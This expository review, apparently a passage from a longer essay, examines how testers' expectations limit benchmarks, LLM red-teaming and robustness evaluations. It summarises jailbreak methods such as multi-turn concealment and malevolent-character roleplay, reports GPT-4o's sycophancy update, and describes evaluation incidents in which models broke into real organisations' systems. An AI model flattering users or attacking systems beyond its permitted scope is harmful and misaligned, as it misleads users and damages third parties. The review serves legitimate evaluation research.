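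The results also suggest that developers can't rely on their own sense of what is difficult. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. A tester who focused on what people find hard would therefore have missed many of the models' failures. The comparison covers only questions written to make some model fail, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary requests.

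### What selection by failure distorts

A benchmark built from failures can't measure how often a model fails in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues say that theirs measures reliability on tasks chosen to expose blind spots, not on a uniform sample of ordinary questions. They report that errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, but 58% of the questions came with a picture, and the share of perception errors might be quite different for real users' questions.

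Selection can also be unfair to the model used to choose the questions. Suppose two models guess at random among three answers, and the authors keep only the questions that the first model got wrong. On those questions, the first model scores zero and the second still scores about 33%, although neither is better.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a milder form of this effect in practice. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy questions from four benchmarks, then tested all the models on the remaining questions. When the filter used the same underlying model as the one being tested, that model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. On MNLI, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after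 filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and the scores were so close together that a few answers could change a model's rank.

Kelly and colleagues partly avoid this problem because 16 of their 18 models came out after they had finished writing questions. But their benchmark could not cover a weakness that none of their earlier models had, even if newer models have it.

The filter also selects for bad questions. Phang and colleagues had five people's labels for each question in two of the benchmarks. The stronger the model they used as a filter, the more those people disagreed about the questions that remained. Some of these questions may be difficult, while others may be ambiguous or labelled with the wrong answer.

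A wrong stored answer is especially likely to survive, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. As an invented example, suppose 2% of draft questions have a wrong stored answer, models always "fail" those, and they also fail on 10% of the sound questions. After filtering, the share with a wrong answer is

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

The filter used to build Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions released in 2025, may have favoured questions with wrong reference answers. Its organisers rejected any question that a leading model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. The filter may not explain all 16, because experts also make mistakes on hard questions without any filter.

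Careful checking reduces the problem, but it takes a lot of work. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 complete families of questions and dropped 64 because too few people could solve the original question. They then audited the remaining 251 and removed another 115, mainly for ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. The checks may also remove questions that reveal real failures, if people find them confusing for the same reason the model does.

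### Questions written by language models

Bean and colleagues found that 31% of the benchmarks they reviewed contained material generated by language models. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its systems could write an evaluation in minutes, compared with days or months for people. It also warned that model-written questions may inherit the model's social biases and false beliefs, and that people still had to check them.

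Checks on a benchmark's quality usually look at one question at a time. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), reviewers checked whether questions in automatically generated benchmarks depended on the material supplied with them, required the intended ability, and had correct stored answers. Fifty nearly identical questions could pass all three checks, because none of the checks measures how much the questions differ from one another.

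Model-written questions are plausibly narrower than human ones. A model that receives a few examples may copy their pattern, as Parmar's students did, and a single model may write far more of a benchmark than any one crowdworker. But a model's training data might also describe more kinds of failure than a small team knows about. Anthropic reported, to its researchers' surprise, that people judged models trained with automated red-teaming to be more harmless than models trained with human red-teaming. That result concerns training rather than benchmarks, and the models may have improved for reasons unrelated to the variety of the attacks.

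A fair comparison would give people and a language model the same instructions and examples, then run equal numbers of the questions each wrote on the same systems. Researchers would need to count the different kinds of failure that each set exposed, rather than the number of questions the systems failed.

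## How red teams decide what to look for

Unlike a benchmark, whose questions are fixed, a red team can follow up on a system's suspicious replies, which should help it find failures nobody planned for. But someone first has to choose the attackers, tell them what to look for, decide what access they get and define success, and any of these decisions can prevent the team from finding a failure.

### Choosing the threat and the people

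A red-team exercise usually starts from a threat model, which describes what could go wrong, how serious it would be and who might cause it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists other early decisions, such as which version of the model testers will use and what instructions they will receive. OpenAI suggests questions for each area of testing but wants the red teamers to help shape them, so outsiders can point out risks the company hadn't thought of.

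If the shop in the refund example hired a red team, the team's threat model would probably include a dishonest customer who talks the assistant into overpaying, but not an honest one who asks for $60, sees no confirmation and asks again. Red teaming grew out of war games and computer security, so its practitioners tend to picture an enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the practice began as a way to challenge a whole plan, and that AI developers have narrowed it to finding flaws in models. They want teams to ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could make the system fail in real use. That question would also cover the honest customer, but Majumdar and colleagues don't test whether teams that ask it find more failures.

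Recruitment narrows the search further. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of a defence against jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The developers invited 405 people, mostly through a public application that asked about their jailbreaking experience. A language model scored the answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the developers chose the highest scorers. This is a sensible way to find people who can break a safeguard, but it would probably miss people who know how ordinary customers behave, such as a cashier who has noticed that they often ask the same question twice.

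### Crowdworkers against a chat assistant

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which researchers asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to get an AI assistant to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Each worker saw a few example topics, wrote a plan of attack and talked to the assistant, usually for no more than four turns. The worker then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

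The workers made 38,961 attacks. In a sample of 1,000, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Some attacks, including a small group about animal abuse, surprised Ganguli and colleagues. But they saw no attacks on the assistant's ability to write code, although the models had learned partly from Python programs.

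The researchers suggest that they might have seen more requests for harmful code if they had recruited more domain experts or mentioned code in the instructions, which they kept loose to encourage creativity. The data can't show whether recruitment or instructions mattered more. The wording may have contributed, since someone trying to make an assistant "say" harmful things might not think of asking it for a harmful program.

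Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found successful types of attack that were missing from the released data, which covered nearly 39,000 attempts by outsiders. In one type, the user asked the model to play a malevolent character.

The number of attempts also overstates their variety, because about 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Some workers reused a sentence template, changing a word or letter for each new attack. Workers on the main recruiting platform earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so they had a reason to work quickly.

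### Where testers get their ideas

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the first two months after ChatGPT appeared. Many found ideas in one another's posts on Twitter, Reddit and chat groups. One interviewee described a core of perhaps a dozen people who kept adopting and varying each other's attacks. Even a professional red team that had begun with an academic framework later started over and did what Twitter users were doing.

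Sharing spreads good attacks quickly, but it may also give separate teams the same blind spots. Most participants kept no organised record of what they had tried, so they would have struggled to notice an area nobody had tested. The community may have been less close than it appears in the interviews, because Inie and colleagues first approached the people most active in online discussions and then asked them to suggest others. This method easily misses people who work alone.

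Later red teamers could also start from published collections of attack prompts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had built or reused such collections. Ten reused existing ones, often to compare their results with earlier work, and generally adopted the collections' definitions of harm. One removed 100 prompts after disagreeing about what counted as a copyright violation, but such challenges were rare.

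People's own priorities also affected what went into a collection. One participant chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because they considered these more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another built a set of prompts about stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Anyone who reuses that set will also be relying on the team's judgement. Size is a poor guide to variety here too. A participant who had used a collection of more than 100 harmful actions found that most entries reworded the same action.

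Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages, as the refund developers did. One of the other three found that a model may refuse a harmful request but comply when the user spreads it over several turns and hides its purpose.

All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from other fields. One pointed out that only a professional could judge whether a model's answer about a chemical weapon was accurate. Majumdar and colleagues repeat a broader claim by Tarleton Gillespie and colleagues that most red teamers employed by companies have little training in language, history, law or ethics. The interviews are weak evidence for that claim, because 15 participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The study also excluded projects on code, security exploits and images, so the interviews can't show whether red teams neglect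 those areas.

### What the instructions change

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some organisers set out detailed categories of harm, while others never explained what would count as harmful. The time allowed ranged from half an hour to two weeks.

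The researchers then measured the effect of instructions in an experiment with a language model as the attacker. They took five real sets of instructions for human red teams, including the one from Ganguli's exercise. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models:

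45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500

Of these, 20,812 gave usable results. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a subcategory, and 17.3% when they also named a particular harm. The differences were larger for some kinds of harm. For harm to autonomy, success fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the most specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% with the broadest instructions to 16.0% with a subcategory, then rose to 22.7% with the most specific. On one heavily guarded model, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most specific ones 5.3%, apparently because the model detected the specific requests and refused them.

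Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. These factors are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models. They still suggest that a success rate means little without knowing what the attackers were looking for.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%) than when they didn't (14.4%). Defining the harm was associated with a lower success rate, 15.1% compared with 18.7%. The five original sets also differed in other ways that could explain these gaps. Examples may raise the success rate while narrowing the search, as sample questions did for the students who wrote benchmark questions.

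A success rate doesn't show how many kinds of failure a team has found. A team that discovers one weakness and repeats it a hundred times could score 100%. The figure also depends on how the team counts. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of an attack that works on 1% of tries. If the team makes 392 tries and records a success when any of them works, the chance of recording a success is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%

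Feffer and colleagues got similar results when they used a stronger model as the attacker. People may respond to instructions differently than models do, and the researchers hope their simulations will encourage studies with human red teams.

### Assigning areas to search

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave human testers much more specific instructions than Ganguli's workers had received. Their program at Google DeepMind generated a separate assignment for each conversation. Each assignment specified a rule for the tester to make the model break, a level of aggressiveness, and a type of use, such as entertainment or looking up information. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also specified a group to target. Testers chose their own topics. The 225 testers held 8,360 conversations and were paid for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

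To see which subjects the testers covered, the researchers compared samples from four sources: STAR, Anthropic's crowdworkers, a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, and conversations real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They sorted the conversations into 20 themes, some of which appear here.

| Theme | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON | STAR | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
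| Gender bias and racism | 215 | 125 | 1,658 | 119 |
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Passwords and account security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| Software and image analysis | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
| All 20 themes | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

The assignments directed people's effort. Gender bias and racism made up 42% of the STAR sample but only 6% of the crowdworkers' sample. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that specific instructions gave them more control without making the conversations more repetitive. But they judged repetitiveness by eye and compared STAR with older exercises on other models, so differences other than the instructions could have affected the result.

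None of the three red-team exercises matched what users complained about. Advice, software and image analysis accounted for 44% of the conversations that users flagged but less than 1% of the red teams' conversations. Users may have flagged answers that were merely useless, so this gap doesn't measure how much serious harm the red teams missed. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the interface was one cause, because their testers couldn't upload documents as ordinary users can. Even testers who thought of a failure involving uploaded documents couldn't have tested for it.

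Assigning combinations of features revealed differences that testing each feature separately would have missed. The model produced more stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although it was not significantly more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about any one race or gender. But the researchers had to choose race and gender in advance, and their assignments left out age and disability. They also limited each assignment to five features because testers can keep only so many in mind.

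### Matching testers to the people affected

Weidinger and colleagues expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group especially well, so they had members of the targeted group make half of the attacks on it and outsiders make the rest. Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in how often their attacks succeeded.

Group membership mattered more when people judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken a rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but that doesn't fit the separate figures for each rule.) For hate speech, the rates were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance.

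Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Matching people to the targeted group therefore changed which responses were judged to be failures, but this study gives no sign that it improved the search for them. A higher rate of objections isn't necessarily more accurate, although Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have a better claim to judge it.

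Raters also disagreed in Ganguli's exercise. Three reviewers read each of the 1,000 sampled conversations and rated the attack's success. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. STAR's raters reached 0.50 on a related measure.

If a team records only the majority's verdict, its report may omit a failure that only some people recognise. When two STAR raters differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings. Some disagreements arose because the instructions left raters unsure, for example, whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules.

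### Personas, outsiders and the public

Recruiting a wide range of people takes time and money, so some teams have a person or a language model invent them instead. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, to a program that rewrites attack prompts. Some personas described experts in a kind of manipulation, and others described everyday users. The researchers wrote a few and had a language model generate the rest to suit each prompt. They tested the attacks on six models.

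| Persona | Successful attacks | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated everyday users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas raised the attack success rate most, and generated personas of everyday users produced the most varied wording. But differently worded attacks may still expose the same failure. Every attack began with a request from an existing list of harms. A persona could change how the program made that request, but it didn't direct the program to look for harms missing from the list.

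Deng and colleagues also let 11 practitioners write personas for the program. Ten described themselves in at least one persona. All were surprised by some of the resulting prompts and said they would not have thought of them. Some were more willing to explore harmful requests through an invented character, and one said that writing "I" felt too close. Everyone worked first without help, then with a list of attack styles, and then with personas, so practice may explain part of any improvement. The study is good evidence that practitioners found the tool useful, but it didn't count the new kinds of failure they found with it.

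Other researchers want the public to take part in red teaming. *Reality Check* (2025) argues, but does not measure, that people without training in adversarial testing can reveal uses that experts don't anticipate, as well as failures across languages and cultures. The DEF CON sample offers limited support for this. It contained 359 conversations about mathematics, compared with seven from Anthropic's crowdworkers and one from STAR, and it also contained many more about passwords than either. Differences in the tasks could explain these gaps, and people at a hacker conference are hardly typical users. The DEF CON participants also paid little attention to the subjects that real users complained about most.

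### The case for relying on experts

Klayman and Ha's case for testing suspected failures first should apply especially well to experts when time is short, because experts' suspicions come partly from failures they have already seen. Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people in which participants without special training could jailbreak models, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. Ganguli and colleagues also found that some crowdworkers were much more effective than others.

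Stanford AIMS Lab compares two ways to divide 50 hours of testing. Fifty people could each spend an hour trying many kinds of attack, or five experts could each spend ten hours on one kind. The larger group would test more broadly. The experts could develop multi-step attacks hard enough to reveal differences between well-defended models, which someone with only an hour might never manage. Detailed assignments could hinder the experts, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest that specialists treat them as a source of ideas rather than a rule.

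This is a strong argument for giving experts most of the testing hours when the failures resemble ones they know. But an expert's record with familiar attacks is weak evidence of their chance of finding an unfamiliar failure. The shop could give 40 of its 50 hours to experienced attackers and divide the rest between a cashier, an accountant and someone who has never used the assistant. It would tell these three only that no customer may receive more than $100 in total, and let them return as the same customer as often as they liked. The accountant might well add up the payments. If the shop recorded who found each failure and how long it took, it would have some basis for changing the split next time.

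## Failures that the developers' own tests missed

Developers rarely publish enough about their tests for outsiders to see what those tests missed. But researchers sometimes re-test another team's system, and companies sometimes explain how they missed a failure. In these cases we can compare what the developers tested with the failures found later, and ask whether the developers' beliefs led them to miss those failures.

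### Defences that withstood only the expected attacks

Image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person should see no important difference. Researchers who propose a defence usually attack it themselves and report its robust accuracy, the share of pictures it still classifies correctly under attack.

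Most attacks follow a gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacking program changes the picture slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this many times:

new picture = trim(current picture + step size × direction of the gradient)

Trimming keeps the total change within a limit. A common limit is 8/255, which means each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

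An attack on a classifier can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit, or because one exists but the gradient doesn't lead to it. The reported accuracy is the same either way, but the classifier is safe only in the first case.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err. The defences came from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and their developers had argued that they withstood attackers who knew how they worked. Seven of them made the gradients used to find adversarial examples useless or misleading, but did not remove the examples themselves. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They could not weaken the claims for the other two defences, both of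 which trained the classifier on adversarial examples.

The table shows three of the seven. The first row uses a different collection of pictures from the other two.

| Defence | Accuracy in the authors' test | Accuracy in the re-test | What the re-test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize and pad each picture at random | 32.8% | 0% | Gradients averaged over many random choices |
| Clean up each picture before classifying it | 46% | 9% | An estimated gradient through the clean-up step |
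| Rewrite colours as strings of ones and zeros, and train on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% | A smooth approximation of the rewriting step |

The developers had attacked the first defence using a few fixed patterns of resizing. They dismissed an attack over more patterns as "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would work. So they had thought of the attack that later succeeded, but left it out of their tests because they expected it to fail.

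In the developers' own tests of the third defence, an attack prepared on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defended model left it at 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less, so these results already showed clearly that the full-access test was missing some of the defence's failures.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defence's apparent strength comes from misleading gradients, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers still began to treat passing all five checks as enough to rule out the problem. A defence could then pass them all and still have misleading gradients.

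Researchers also began to use adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. Almost no authors used them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got round all 13 defences they examined from leading conferences, though they didn't always reduce a defence's accuracy to zero. Many authors had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

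Tramèr and colleagues first read each paper for reasons the defence might still fail. They then built simpler attacks from well-known tools, and no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer from the result what share of all defences would fail. But they chose the defences before knowing the outcome and reported on every one.

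### A newer defence and a faulty re-test

The problem has continued. In 2024 two researchers proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which processes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions of different layers of the network. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on one collection of small pictures and from 48% to 14% on another.

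On the first collection, an ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54%. The researchers then attacked a version of the defence that simply averaged the guesses, and tried the resulting pictures on the real defence, where accuracy fell to 33%. Averaging over the defence's random choices reduced it to 27.5%, and further adjustments reduced it to 11%. The researchers used only 100 test pictures, but the drop was too large to be due to chance.

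Zhang and colleagues also showed that an existing check would have exposed the weakness of the original test. In this check, the tester retrains the last layer of the classifier so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example within the limit, then runs the attack. The original attack passed only 60% of the time. Like planting artificial faults in a program, the check measures how well the test works, and the tester doesn't have to guess in advance why the attack might fail.

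The re-testers made a mistake of their own. Their first version reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that their program ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the limit from the previous round's picture instead of the original. The changes could therefore add up to

20 × 8/255 = 160/255

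Fort, one of the defence's two inventors, had good reason to doubt the re-testers' result. The re-testers had less reason to doubt it, because published defences of this kind nearly always fail. They acknowledged the error, and their corrected figures still show a large drop. They now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program.

Fort also questioned how researchers decide what counts as a failure. If altering an image within the 8/255 limit changes the classifier's label, they count it as a failure because they assume a person would still see the same thing. Fort showed a lecture audience two altered pictures with a short list of possible labels, and the audience chose the same labels as the classifier, including "road" for a picture that had originally shown a house. Two pictures are weak evidence, but they suggest that some supposed failures may be reasonable answers.

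*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the same problem in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers kept testing new defences against fixed attacks, and simple changes to those attacks recovered substantially more data. Safeguards for deployed models that handle both text and images are also incomplete. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale.

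### Belief, motive or skill?

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools, so a lack of tools can't explain most of these misses. The amount of computing required is a partial explanation at best. The developers of another randomised defence had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues broke it by taking many steps and averaging the gradient over ten random choices at each step.

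Incentives are harder to rule out. Researchers who find a flaw in their own defence may lose a publication. The teams behind the 13 defences in the 2020 study probably didn't hide flaws they knew about, because they all shared their code, and all but one team, which didn't reply, accepted that the attacks worked. But someone who wants a defence to succeed may stop attacking it once the results look good, without intending to mislead anyone.

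The re-testers also had more practice than the original authors. Nicholas Carlini took part in the 2018, 2020 and 2024 re-evaluations, and Florian Tramèr in the last two. Because the two groups differed in experience and motive as well as expectations, the re-tests can't isolate the effect of expectations.

Publication could produce the same pattern even if most researchers test carefully. Defences look better when tested against weak attacks, and reviewers may prefer impressive results, so poorly tested defences would be more likely to appear at conferences.

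### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of the update in unusual detail.

Before launch, OpenAI measured the model's performance in mathematics, coding and chat, along with its personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The results were generally good.

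Expert testers also tried the model by talking to it. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style. No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked it.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process. So the company knew about the risk but didn't test for it. Its beliefs may have made a test seem less urgent, since it expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and had not made personal advice a primary focus.

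The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users would also do well in the test. The refund oracle that checked only single payments had a similar weakness, because it repeated the mistake in the code.

OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and neglecting how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This explanation is reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum. The company later added that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial alone.

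After the testers raised doubts about the update, OpenAI considered holding it back but launched it because users seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision. At that point, the mistake was to trust users' apparent approval over the testers' doubts. Commercial incentives could also have favored launching.

The decision may also look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. As an invented example, suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers say that something feels off about 90% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. When they complain, the chance that the update is bad is

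(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

Three out of four complaints would then be false alarms. OpenAI gave no figures for how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning was.

OpenAI responded by adding evaluations for sycophancy. It also promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. The second change could help with failures that no evaluation covers yet, if testers notice them.

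### Simulations connected to the real internet

To measure a model's hacking ability, testers often hide information on a simulated network and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of these simulations, built by the testing company Irregular, were connected to the real internet, although its Claude models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet from a supposedly isolated Irregular test.

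Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies and states that neither knew the connection was open. It also suggests why nobody looked harder: a test with only fictional scenarios may seem low-risk. That reasoning depends on the network being sealed, and anyone who believed it was sealed had little reason to watch for damage outside.

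Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on how the test environment was configured, with no second layer of protection. A company-wide security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

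Sampling was unlikely to reveal the problem. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, so the chance that a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one is

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 4%

The internet connection itself would have been much easier to find, because it was also open in runs where the model did nothing wrong. A tester could have found it by trying to load a public web page from inside the simulation. Anthropic now wants testers to check that the simulation is isolated from the internet before every evaluation.

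According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers also believed that no real organisation used the name they gave a fictional target company. They typically check such names, but the initial review missed a little-known website with the same name, and several models attacked that site. The engineers knew that names could clash, so the failure came from a faulty check rather than an overlooked risk. Even a correct check can become outdated when someone registers a new website, so Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run.

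Time pressure may have contributed. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of runs, and the incidents usually began after hundreds of steps. That helps explain why nobody read enough transcripts. Testing the connection takes very little time, however, so the shared belief that the network was sealed better explains why nobody did it. Each company may also have expected the other to check.

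Anthropic's beliefs about where to look also affected its investigation. It first searched the runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August it found more runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other incident as severe.

Anthropic's pre-release tests of model behaviour had also never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. The company has added such a test and expects that its tests still have other gaps.

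### Why belief is hard to prove afterwards

In July, Anthropic concluded from its models' written reasoning that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it had decided that it should not have relied on that reasoning alone. Its researchers had rerun parts of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

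Companies' explanations of their own failures need similar caution. Companies write them after learning what went wrong, and may find it easier to admit an oversight than a risk they chose to take, though OpenAI did admit that it had overruled its testers. The missing test also seems obvious once a failure is public. Judging the developers fairly would require considering the other tests that looked equally worthwhile beforehand and would have found nothing.

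The record includes only failures that someone discovered. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion. By contrast, anyone who used ChatGPT could see its sycophancy.

Outsiders may discover some kinds of missed failures more often than others, which can distort how common each cause appears. Suppose developers miss 100 failures, half because they didn't expect them and half because they ran out of time. If outsiders later discover 20% of the unexpected failures and 60% of the others, the record will contain 10 and 30. Mistaken expectations would then seem to explain a quarter of the misses instead of half. If surprising failures attract more attention, mistaken expectations could instead appear more common than they are.

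The nine defences from 2018 are in one respect a better sample than the company incidents, because Athalye and colleagues re-tested every accepted defence of a certain kind, including the two that held up. No comparable list exists for commercial models, because developers have little reason to publish flaws that they found with an unusual test and fixed before launch. Companies could start one by having outsiders re-test a random selection of releases.

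## Property-based testing

A developer who writes tests one at a time has to think of every input. In property-based testing, the developer writes a general rule about the program's behaviour and lets software choose the inputs. The developer still decides which rule to check and what kinds of input the software generates.

### How the method works

A property is a condition that must hold for every valid input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express it roughly like this, where f is the program, f(x) is its output and P is the condition:

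for every input x: if x is valid, then P(x, f(x)) is true

There are usually too many inputs to check them all, so the test checks a sample. The developer writes a generator, which is code that draws inputs, and an oracle, which checks the condition for each input. A library such as QuickCheck (for Haskell) or Hypothesis (for Python) then runs the test on many inputs, 100 by default in Hypothesis.

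*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program that loses repeated numbers. The generator draws random lists of whole numbers. If the only property tested is that the output is in order, the program passes even when it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. To catch the bug, the developer also has to require that the output contain each number as many times as the input does. The test then fails as soon as the generator draws a list with a repeat that the program drops.

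The failing list may be long, so the library shrinks it. It tries shorter lists and smaller numbers, and keeps any simpler version that still fails. Here it could end with the list [0, 0], which makes the cause easier to see.

A generator can produce an empty list or a negative number even if nobody thought of that case, but it produces only the kinds of input its author described.

### A generator for the refund assistant

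The refund developers could use their specification that one customer's refunds never total more than $100 as the property. A generator that produces only single requests would never find the flaw, no matter what amounts it tried or how long it ran.

Suppose the generator instead draws two whole-dollar requests, each from $1 to $100. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs. The faulty code pays both requests, so the test fails whenever they add up to more than $100. If the first request is for $1, only a second request for $100 does this. If the first is for $2, there are two such amounts, and so on up to $100, when any second request will do. The number of failing pairs is

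1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100 = 5,050

A random pair therefore exposes the flaw 50.5% of the time, and the chance that ten random pairs all miss it is less than one in a thousand. Shrinking might then reduce a failing pair such as $83 and $64 to $1 and $100, which shows that neither request has to exceed the limit on its own.

The range of amounts also matters. If the generator draws amounts from $1 to $50, no pair can total more than $100. If it draws from $1 to $10,000, the code blocks nearly every request, and the same 5,050 failing pairs are among 100 million possible pairs. A run of 100 pairs would then have about a 0.5% chance of finding one.

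Somebody also has to think of generating sequences of requests. A developer who had thought of a second request could have found this flaw with one handwritten test of two $60 requests. With a generator, the developer doesn't have to guess which amounts will reveal the flaw.

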